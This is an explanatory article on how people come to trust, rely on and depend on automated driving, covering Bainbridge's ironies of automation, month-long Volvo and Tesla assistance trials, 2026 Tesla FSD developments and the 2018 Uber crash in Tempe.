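# Human dependence on automated driving: trust, habit, lost skills and the question of total dependence

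## What trust, habit and dependence mean in automated driving

In automated driving, hardware and software do part or all of the driving continuously, unlike emergency braking, which acts only for a moment. The term covers cars that need a driver's constant attention and cars that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Engineers and psychologists were studying how people come to rely on automatic systems well before such cars existed, mostly in aircraft and industrial plants, and much of the vocabulary used to discuss drivers comes from that work.

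A family might move through the whole range of automated driving within a few years. A parent buys a car that steers and holds its speed on the way to school. The parent still watches the road. Later, as robotaxi services reach more cities, the parent takes one to work and reads email in the back seat. After some months of uneventful rides, the parent books one through their teenager's account and sends the child to school in it alone. By then the parent no longer steers or watches the road, and no adult is in the car to step in. These changes alone don't show whether the family could still get the child to school without an automated car.

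### Who watches the road

Engineers and regulators classify these systems by the SAE levels, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive everywhere in all conditions). *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), published by the engineers' association SAE International and the standards body ISO, defines the levels. Only Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter much for dependence. They differ in who watches the road and in who is the fallback, meaning whoever drives when the system cannot.

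| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Human driver | Human driver |
| 3 | System | System | Human, who must take over on request |
| 4 | System, within set conditions | System | System |

From here on, "driver assistance" refers to Level 2. SAE uses that label for Level 1, where the system handles steering or speed but not both. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA calls Level 2 "additional driver assistance", which is closer to how drivers talk. SAE (2021) states in its public chart of the levels that a person who has these features switched on is driving, even if they are not steering and have both feet off the pedals.

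At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road, for instance in dense freeway traffic, but must stay available for a takeover, when a human resumes control. A Level 4 car, or driverless car, must be able to bring itself to a stop or some other low-risk state after a serious fault, without help from anyone inside. A robotaxi is a driverless car that passengers hire by the ride.

The levels describe the role that a design gives to each party, which may differ from what the people in the car do. ISO/SAE give the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on. That person still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. Likewise, an assisted car does not become Level 3 when the parent driving it glances at a phone.

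### Trust and reliance

That parent might distrust the car and look at the phone anyway, or trust it fully and still watch the road out of conscience, so trust and reliance need separate definitions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In a car, this means expecting the system to do the task when it matters. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the task to the system, whatever the person says about trusting it.

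Lee and See link trust to reliance through a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour. An operator may trust a system but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. People may also use a system they don't fully trust, as when a parent with no other way to get a child to school books a robotaxi despite misgivings. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, but the most widely used definition at the time of their review, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, made it a willingness to be vulnerable, which is nearer to an intention. In a survey, asking people whether they would ride in a robotaxi therefore measures something different from asking whether they expect it to drive well.

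Lee and See also distinguish between trust based on a machine's past performance, on an understanding of how it works, and on a view of what its designers built it to do. A robotaxi passenger's trust rests mostly on performance. Lee and See cite research on trust between people which suggests that trust with a single basis can be fragile, so a parent whose confidence comes only from smooth rides might lose it quickly after a bad one. They also note that trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, as in the third stage of the family's story, when a parent at work cannot watch how the car drives the child.

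Whether trust helps or harms depends on how well it fits the machine. In *The more you know*, a study of highly automated driving, Kraus et al. (2019) call trust calibrated when it corresponds exactly to what the system can do, and they recognise it by the absence of both misuse and disuse. Those two terms come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to miss its failures. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms. Some paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automatic controllers and lost part of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley add a third failing, abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task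 without regard for how the people around it will then perform.

Calibrated trust has to match the system's performance in the current conditions rather than its average performance. Lee and See call this specificity. A driver may be right that the car can handle nearly everything and still be badly wrong on the one stretch where low sun stops its camera from seeing the road. *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (Liu and Hiraoka, 2019) discusses such a crash, which was fatal and happened in the United States in June 2016. The camera of a Level 2 system failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway in strong sunlight. The driver had held the steering wheel for 25 seconds in the 37 minutes before the crash.

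Those 25 seconds measure reliance. Liu and Hiraoka reasonably infer overtrust from them, though they concede that nobody can observe a driver's trust directly and that drivers themselves can usually judge it only afterwards. They define overtrust as trusting a system that cannot handle the task, and a person in a moving car has difficulty knowing whether the system can handle it.

Complacency means checking a system less than its real failure rate warrants. It is easily confused with high trust, but seldom checking a machine that almost never fails may be the right amount of checking, depending on how serious a failure would be. One experiment in Lee and See's review suggests that a person's general attitudes may not be a reliable guide to complacency. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman grouped people by their scores on a complacency questionnaire and had them monitor automation of constant reliability.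 The high scorers caught 53.4 per cent of its failures and the low scorers 18.7 per cent, the opposite of what their scores would suggest. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

Habit is behaviour that a familiar situation sets off without a fresh decision. The parent who used to weigh up the traffic and the weather before switching on the assistance now presses the button at the same freeway ramp every morning. Trust may have started the behaviour but is no longer needed to sustain it, so a drop in trust may take a while to change what the parent does. Checking can also become a useful habit, as when a driver looks in the mirrors every few seconds with the system on.

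### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked how reliance might wear away a skill. She wrote about process plants, with some examples from flight decks, and drew on other people's studies to make her argument. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe it more sharply as a solution that increases the problem.

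The argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate. So the machine does the routine work, while the human has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, both of which are harder than they look.

Taking over from an automatic system requires skill. Bainbridge pointed to studies of plant operators who had to move a process to a new setting. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to the new level, while with inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. She wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine sense of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator who has been monitoring an automatic process may therefore perform like an inexperienced one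 when taking over. Something has usually gone wrong by then and requires unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than average, but has lost some through disuse.

Knowledge also depends on use. People more readily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need to know its current state. Bainbridge reported that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to act at once has no time to do this, and so has little information to act on.

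Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. No display can remove a further difficulty, which is that operators must judge whether the automatic control is working well, even though the plant has it because it does the job better than they do.

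As remedies, Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

The argument about plant operators applies fairly well to a parent using driver assistance. The system handles steady freeway driving, but the parent must still react when a truck pulls across the road, and has less recent practice at steering out of trouble with every month that passes. This is an inference from plants to cars, however, and the two differ. A parent who uses assistance only on the freeway still drives by hand everywhere else, which is more practice than many plant operators got. But the parent has far less time, with only seconds to react to the truck. Bainbridge thought manual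 intervention was workable where an operator could leave the process for several minutes while working out what was wrong. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

Driverless cars use another solution she described, in which the machine shuts itself down where that is simple and cheap. Passengers then don't need to know how to take over, so their lost driving skill matters only when no ride is available.

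*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (2012) compared Bainbridge's paper with three later fields of technology and concluded that speed and reliability had improved but the ironies persisted. These ironies do not show that automation makes travel more dangerous overall. Casner (2019), in *What Do We Tell Drivers*, notes that automation sometimes taxed pilots' attention and fundamentally changed their job, yet the aviation crash rate was at a historic low. People can get worse at a rare task while the system as a whole gets safer, provided the task is rare enough or training maintains the skill.

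Her paper describes two problems that later writers name separately. The veteran who loses the touch is an example of deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. But Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. This is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a machine always did the task. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) raise the same worry about AI agents, software that carries out long tasks with little human direction. People who learn a task with such help may never build the knowledge they would need to supervise it. This is a position paper about software, so it gives a reason to study never-skilling in driving but no evidence that it happens there. The family's teenager is the obvious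 person to study, because someone who grows up with robotaxis and never takes a driving test cannot drive, even though they have not lost a skill.

### From trust to dependence

These ideas suggest a chain in which trust leads to reliance, and prolonged reliance becomes habit. People then practise driving less. As fewer people practise or pay for the older ways of getting about, fewer of those alternatives survive. The chain ends in dependence, a state in which it would be hard to stop using the system because skills or alternatives have gone.

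Each link in the chain is a separate claim and can fail on its own. People do not always rely on a machine that works. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. Someone who uses driving assistance twice a year on a long trip, and thinks about it each time, may rely on it without forming a habit. A habit of using it on the commute takes away little practice if most of the week's driving happens elsewhere, and how fast a driver's skill fades with a given loss of practice has to be measured. Alternatives to automated driving can shrink even when nobody has lost any skill, and they can stay plentiful in a city where half the adults cannot drive.

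Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, and their findings give some support for the order of the chain. They placed trust among the preconditions for working with automation, and reliance and the loss of knowledge through inactivity among its long-term effects. But they derived this order by sorting the results of separate studies, which is weaker evidence than following the same people from one stage to the next. They also asked how far findings about nuclear plants and plane crashes apply to ordinary office work, and the same caution applies to everyday driving.

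The last link is dependence, a word that is often used too loosely. A parent who owns a car and drives it well may simply prefer the robotaxi. Giving up the service would take an extra hour a day and some patience. Many people would call that dependence, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition because the parent still has the skill and the alternatives. Ride counts and satisfaction surveys can establish only this kind of preference.

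A parent who has not driven for ten years and no longer dares to take the freeway has lost an ability that their grown child, who never learned to drive, never had. Both may still believe they could drive if they had to, so only a test of what they can do without the system would reveal the problem. Lessons and practice can fix it, given time.

A family can also lose its other ways to make a trip even if every adult in it still drives well. It may have sold its second car because it no longer needed it, and the school district may have cut the bus route because too few children rode the bus. Practicing driving won't bring the route back. While the robotaxis run, this family looks the same to an observer as the one that merely prefers them, but if the service stops, this family has no other way to make the trip.

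## Drivers who used Volvo and Tesla assistance for a month

Researchers can observe the early stages of this chain in cars already on the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body in the United States, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied volunteers who borrowed cars with driver assistance for a month, using cameras to film them on their ordinary trips. They published one study in 2020 and two in 2024. Each found that drivers gave more of their attention to other things while the system was on, and in most cases this increased as the weeks passed. It is less certain whether this amounts to habit.

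### The Volvo trials

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes the earliest study, which had 20 volunteers from Massachusetts. Ten drove a Land Rover with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead but leaves the steering to the driver. The other ten drove a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, which adds steering within the lane. The researchers recorded how often people handled a phone or the car's controls and how often they took both hands off the wheel. At first, having the systems on made little or no difference to this behavior. After a month, drivers did these things more often with the systems on, and the increase was larger with Pilot Assist.

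The researchers later found errors in the coding of the Volvo footage. They recoded all of it and dropped the Land Rover data, which had no apparent errors but had not gone through the same checks. The corrected figures are higher than the originals. According to IIHS, the ten Volvo drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

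The figure of 17 is based on little driving time. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same ten drivers alongside 19 others. In the last two weeks of the month, the ten used Pilot Assist for about one recorded hour between them and had both hands off the wheel for 6.2 per cent of it, or just under four minutes. The correction also seems to apply the 17 to the wrong comparison. In the 2024 paper, the odds of driving hands-free in those two weeks were 17.4 times as high with Pilot Assist as without any automation, and 9.6 times as high as with Pilot Assist at the start of the month. The odds of distraction rose by a factor of 3.3 over the month, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.96 to 11.2, so even this estimate is just compatible with no change.

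The 2024 study covered 29 commuters from the Boston area and 139 hours of freeway driving. Volvo's dealer updated the cars' software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A, the ten drivers from 2020, drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which seems to have kept the automatic steering working on more kinds of road. Group C drove after the second, which made the reminders to hold the wheel more urgent. The table gives the percentage of time each group spent on "visual-manual" activity, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

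| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours on Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2, then 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 18.0, then 7.9 |

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS's public statement on the two later studies, reports that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. For groups A and B, this was true only in the second half of the month. In the first half, they were less distracted with the system on than when driving by hand. This pattern would fit drivers who were wary of the system at first and watched the road less as they came to trust it, though nobody measured their trust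 from week to week.

The groups also differed in what else they did while driving. Group A took their hands off the wheel and handled their phones more. Group B almost never let go of the wheel and used electronics less as the month went on, but ate and groomed themselves far more. Reagan and colleagues suggest that electronics use may have fallen because Massachusetts was then debating a ban on handheld phones. Measuring only phone use or only hands on the wheel would have missed the change in one group or the other.

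Group C does not fit this pattern, because its drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start and stayed at about that level. Their software differed from that of the other groups, and the researchers had also recruited them for their freeway mileage and given them training that emphasised the system's benefits. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, suggests that long exposure to roads where the system works well may bring on distraction sooner. This is plausible because group C's drivers averaged two recorded hours each on Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, compared with about ten minutes for group A's. Perhaps group C went through the same change within days, and averaging over two weeks hid it. The study cannot distinguish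 this from the possibility that the researchers had recruited people who were already more willing to do other things at the wheel.

All three groups also used Pilot Assist less as the month went on, with its share of the recorded driving falling from 28 to 16 per cent. If switching it on had been becoming a habit, one would expect the share to hold steady or rise. Groups A and B did more while the system was on, but some of the more cautious drivers may have stopped using it, leaving the bolder ones to dominate the later figures.

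### Fourteen people new to Autopilot

The Tesla study covers much more driving per person. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 drivers, 12 of them men, who had never used driver assistance. Each received an hour and a half of instruction and had the use of a 2020 Model 3 for a month. The car had Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control.

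Autopilot checked that drivers were paying attention by using a sensor in the steering wheel to measure turning force. When the sensor had detected none for a while, a grey icon of two hands on a wheel appeared on the central screen, with a flashing blue light and an instruction to apply slight force to the wheel. The driver could stop the reminder by nudging the wheel or using certain controls beside it. If the driver did neither, usually for up to about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car began sounding tones. As a last resort, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

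The 14 drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, one every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes at 60 miles an hour. Only 72 of the warnings (1.9 per cent) went beyond the grey icon. Of these, 16 ended in a lockout, an average of one every 760 miles. This average is not typical of the drivers, because one had 12 of the lockouts, three others shared the remaining four, and ten had none.

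Over the month, reminders that stopped at the grey icon rose 26 per cent, from an estimated 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles. Escalations fell 64 per cent, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. In the raw counts, drivers let 4.6 per cent of warnings escalate in week one (38 of 831) and 0.8 per cent in week four (9 of 1,113).

A warning escalates only if the driver fails to respond to the icon in time, so the fall in escalations reflects how drivers dealt with reminders and doesn't show how attentive they were between them. A driver who looks at a phone for a minute, nudges the wheel when the light flashes and goes back to the phone never causes an escalation. The footage suggests that more of the drivers' behaviour came to look like this. Mueller and colleagues coded hands, eyes and activities from ten seconds before each warning to ten seconds after it. Around reminders that did not escalate, the share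 of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one. The share spent looking away from both the road and the car's screen rose by 9 points, and so did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving.

In week one, 80 per cent of the reminders came when drivers already had a hand on the wheel but were not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. By week four, the figure was 43 per cent. The overall rise of 26 per cent in reminders therefore understates the increase in those given to drivers who had let go of the wheel.

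When reminded to hold the wheel, drivers whose hands were off it took about as long to put one back in week four (2.8 seconds) as in week one. But in week four they took both hands off again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped. A simple reminder also drew their eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77 per cent of the time before it appeared and 56 per cent while it was showing, because they looked at the screen where the icon was.

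We don't know how dangerous this is. Crash risk rises with the length of a glance away from the road, so many short lapses might be safer than a few long ones. But IIHS notes that lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are worth little. The researchers analysed only the seconds around warnings, not whole trips, and did not compare crashes, so the study cannot settle the question. The Volvo study did not measure crashes either, and Reagan and colleagues write that it is unclear whether people are safer with such systems than without them. In principle, a driver who eats at the wheel could be safer in a car that holds its lane than in one without assistance.

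### How a repeated response becomes a habit

Psychologists broadly agree that habits form through repetition. Each time a person responds in the same way to the same situation, or cue, the link between cue and response grows stronger and the person needs to deliberate less. The role of reward is less settled. Older behaviourist theories held that repetition built a habit only if something pleasant followed. Later work leaves open whether behaviour that is already pleasant in itself needs an outside reward each time.

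Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*, measured the process day by day. They asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose a healthy behaviour and attach it to a daily event, for example eating fruit with lunch. For 84 days the volunteers reported whether they had done it and rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I do without thinking". The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's scores:

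$$y = a - be^{-cx}$$

$y$ is automaticity on a scale from 0 to 42, $x$ is the day, $a$ is the plateau that the person approaches, $b$ is the distance from the starting level to the plateau, and $c$ is how quickly the person approaches it. Each repetition adds less automaticity than the one before. The curve fitted well for 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data. Among those 39, the median time to reach 95 per cent of the plateau was 66 days, with a range from 18 to 254. The longest times are extrapolations, since the study ended on day 84. Missing a single day made no lasting difference.

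A four-week car trial is short on this scale. With the median values of the three constants ($a$ = 35, $b$ = 30, $c$ = 0.042), automaticity starts at 5 and reaches about 26 on day 28, still some way below 35. Any given volunteer may not have followed that curve, but it suggests that many people's automaticity would still be rising after a month.

*Time to Form a Habit*, a later review by Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), found 20 studies with 2,601 participants, but only four of the studies reported how long habits took to form. The medians were 59 days and 66 days, the latter from Lally's study. Means ran as high as 154 days, for stretching in the evening, and individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. In the study with the 59-day median, only 23 per cent of participants reached the threshold for a habit. The reviewers rated 11 of the 20 studies as having a high risk of bias. The review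 covers only healthy behaviour that people were trying to adopt, such as flossing or exercise, whereas nobody in the car trials was trying to form a habit of looking away.

The nudge in response to Autopilot's reminder fits the account best. The cue is always the same icon and flashing light, the response is small, and the reward is immediate, because the light stops and the driver can go back to what they were doing. The 14 drivers averaged 276 warnings each, or about ten a day, though the number varied widely between them. Lally's volunteers met their cue only once a day. If repetitions matter more than days, a month could well be long enough for a habit to form.

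Even so, habit is an inference here, because nobody asked the drivers whether they nudged the wheel without thinking. Mueller and colleagues describe people learning the timing of the reminders and finding windows of opportunity for other activities, but a person can use such a window deliberately. One could test whether the behavior was habit or strategy by changing the conditions. In heavy rain, a driver acting from habit would presumably be slower to put the phone away than one who was weighing up the risk.

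The evidence is even weaker that drivers formed a habit of switching the system on, like the parent who presses the button at the same ramp each morning. None of these studies reports whether drivers switched it on at the same places, and use of Pilot Assist fell. Gardner (2024) argues in *What is habit and how can it be used* that habit may be neither necessary nor sufficient to sustain a change in behaviour, so even reliance that lasts for years may not depend on habit.

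### Watching the eyes and sharing the wheel

Checking attention by measuring force on the steering wheel encourages drivers to apply force to it. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in the institute's 2024 statement that drivers who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that. The obvious remedy is to measure something closer to attention, such as where the driver is looking. A camera facing the driver can track the direction of the head or eyes, and software can issue a warning when they turn away from the road for too long. The Model 3s in the study had such a camera, but Autopilot did not then use it to monitor drivers. Gaze is a better measure than steering force because a driver must look at a hazard to see it, but it is still a proxy, since a person can look at the road while thinking about something else. Mueller and colleagues note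 that no technology on the market can tell what a driver is thinking.

The same study gives some reason to think that firmer consequences work. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and the driver who had most of them became quicker to respond. This is weak evidence, because it comes largely from one driver, and three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on within about five minutes. The researchers suggest that warnings might start earlier, escalate faster and take account of how often a driver has already needed them, but they have not tested this.

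Another approach is to give drivers something to do. Some systems stop steering when the driver turns the wheel, so a driver who wants a little more room beside a truck has to reactivate the system afterwards. Others allow shared steering, in which the driver can move the car within its lane while the system keeps helping. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used assistance from Ford, Nissan/Infiniti, General Motors or Tesla. Only the Ford and Nissan/Infiniti systems allowed shared steering.

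The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. When the car was passing a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, owners with shared steering were 40 per cent less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48 per cent less likely when the pickup had been weaving. They were also more likely to say they would steer to one side. Most owners in both groups believed that their own system shared the steering, so knowledge of the design is unlikely to explain the difference. Months of steering without penalty might explain it, which would make this a useful habit. But the owners had chosen their cars, and people who buy a Ford may differ from people who buy a Tesla. The owners were also responding to videos, and they may act differently on the road.

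### Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in 2026

The cars in these trials are now old. Tesla's current system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes, so it can handle much of a trip across town as well as the freeway. Despite its name, it is still driver assistance. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that Tesla has renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving as it seeks approval across the European Union, where Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium have given provisional consent. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that a US subscription costs $99 a month, half the price before April 2024. The lower price means more people can afford to use the system every day and form a habit.

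CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that Tesla requires a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel for both Autopilot and FSD. Many owners say the systems let them take their hands off for long periods. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks. ClubAlfa's *Tesla, automobilisti sorpresi a dormire mentre l’auto continua a viaggiare* (2026) notes that the cabin camera now checks whether the driver is watching the road, in addition to the checks at the wheel. The Autopilot trial suggests that drivers learn more from what the software enforces than from the manual.

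Tesla has also been reducing the reminders. SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* cites Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that version 14.3.3 of the software nags drivers less. This could be an improvement, since many of the old reminders went to people who were holding the wheel. It could also let drivers stop paying attention for longer without being reminded. The effect depends on how well the camera recognises inattention, which a count of reminders does not measure.

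In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked the US transport secretary what regulators were doing about Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep. In his letter he cited 43 videos that NBC News had collected, 17 of them from 2026. Authorities have not verified the videos as incidents, and no one can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many trips went unfilmed. Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message in a 2025 update, which EcoloAuto's *Somnolence détectée, FSD suggéré* (2026) quotes as "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". The recommendation is odd because the system depends on the alertness of a driver the car has just identified as drowsy.

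Single crashes are hard to interpret as well. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends stresses that investigators had not confirmed this, and he had a reason to blame the car. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in a different case from July, the driver had overridden the system. Courts can divide responsibility. Gizmodo's *3 million teslas get one step closer to a recall* notes that in March 2026 a judge upheld a $243 million verdict against Tesla, which a jury had found partly liable for a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019.

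Tesla says FSD is ten times safer than human drivers, and US senators have asked for proof, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). Whatever the true figure, a crash rate for a supervised system measures the car and its driver together. It leaves out crashes that an attentive driver prevented by taking over, so it does not show how the car would do with a driver who had stopped watching.

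The US regulator, NHTSA, has two open inquiries into FSD. One, from October 2025, covers 2.88 million cars and more than 50 reports of traffic violations, as well as a series of crashes. The other concerns poor visibility and bears more directly on reliance. It began in October 2024 as a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars, and in March 2026 NHTSA (2026) upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which now covers 3.2 million. The agency is examining whether the software detects when glare, dust or similar conditions have degraded its view and alerts the driver with enough time to respond. It lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that in many of the crashes the agency reviewed, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that a later update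 might have affected three of the crashes.

How much warning drivers need depends on what they are doing when the alert comes. In the Autopilot trial, people whose hands were off the wheel took 2.6 seconds on average to put one back after the first reminder. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 250 feet in the time it takes them just to touch the wheel.

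## The 2018 Tempe crash and the difficulty of watching an automated car

The operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had the job of watching the road, unlike the volunteers in the month-long trials, who were making their own everyday trips. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was looking down for most of the six seconds before the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide avenue.

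Uber was developing a driverless car and had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own automated driving system, which did all the driving on mapped routes. During tests, an operator had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, much like a driver using driver-assistance features. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's data and video from inside the cabin, which gave it an unusually full record of what the operator and the car were each doing.

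### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 miles an hour. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and street lights lit the road.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing detected yet | Looks down |
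| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | Looking down |
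| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; emergency; holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

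The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object with no history of movement, although she was walking steadily across the road. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict her path, it predicted that she would continue along the traffic lane she was in, as a vehicle or bicycle would. The designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

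Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no need. During that second, the car did not brake while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared could no longer prevent a collision, the car would sound an alert and slow down only gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

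That left it entirely to the operator to prevent a crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to avoid the crash. At the same hour four nights later, a police officer driving the same car at walking pace could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no use then. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the 45-mile-an-hour speed limit to travel a third of a mile. It came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

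### How one person came to be watching alone

When this operator began her training, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A second person could have spotted a hazard and would have discouraged the operator from watching television.

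Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a British test centre recreated the crash on a track with a dummy and also found that the standard car avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

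A camera recorded every operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually after someone had reported a problem. Through these reviews, Uber caught 18 operators using their phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked the recordings of the Tempe operator, who had driven the route 73 times with the system on and had received an award for her performance.

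The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing causes it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

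Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

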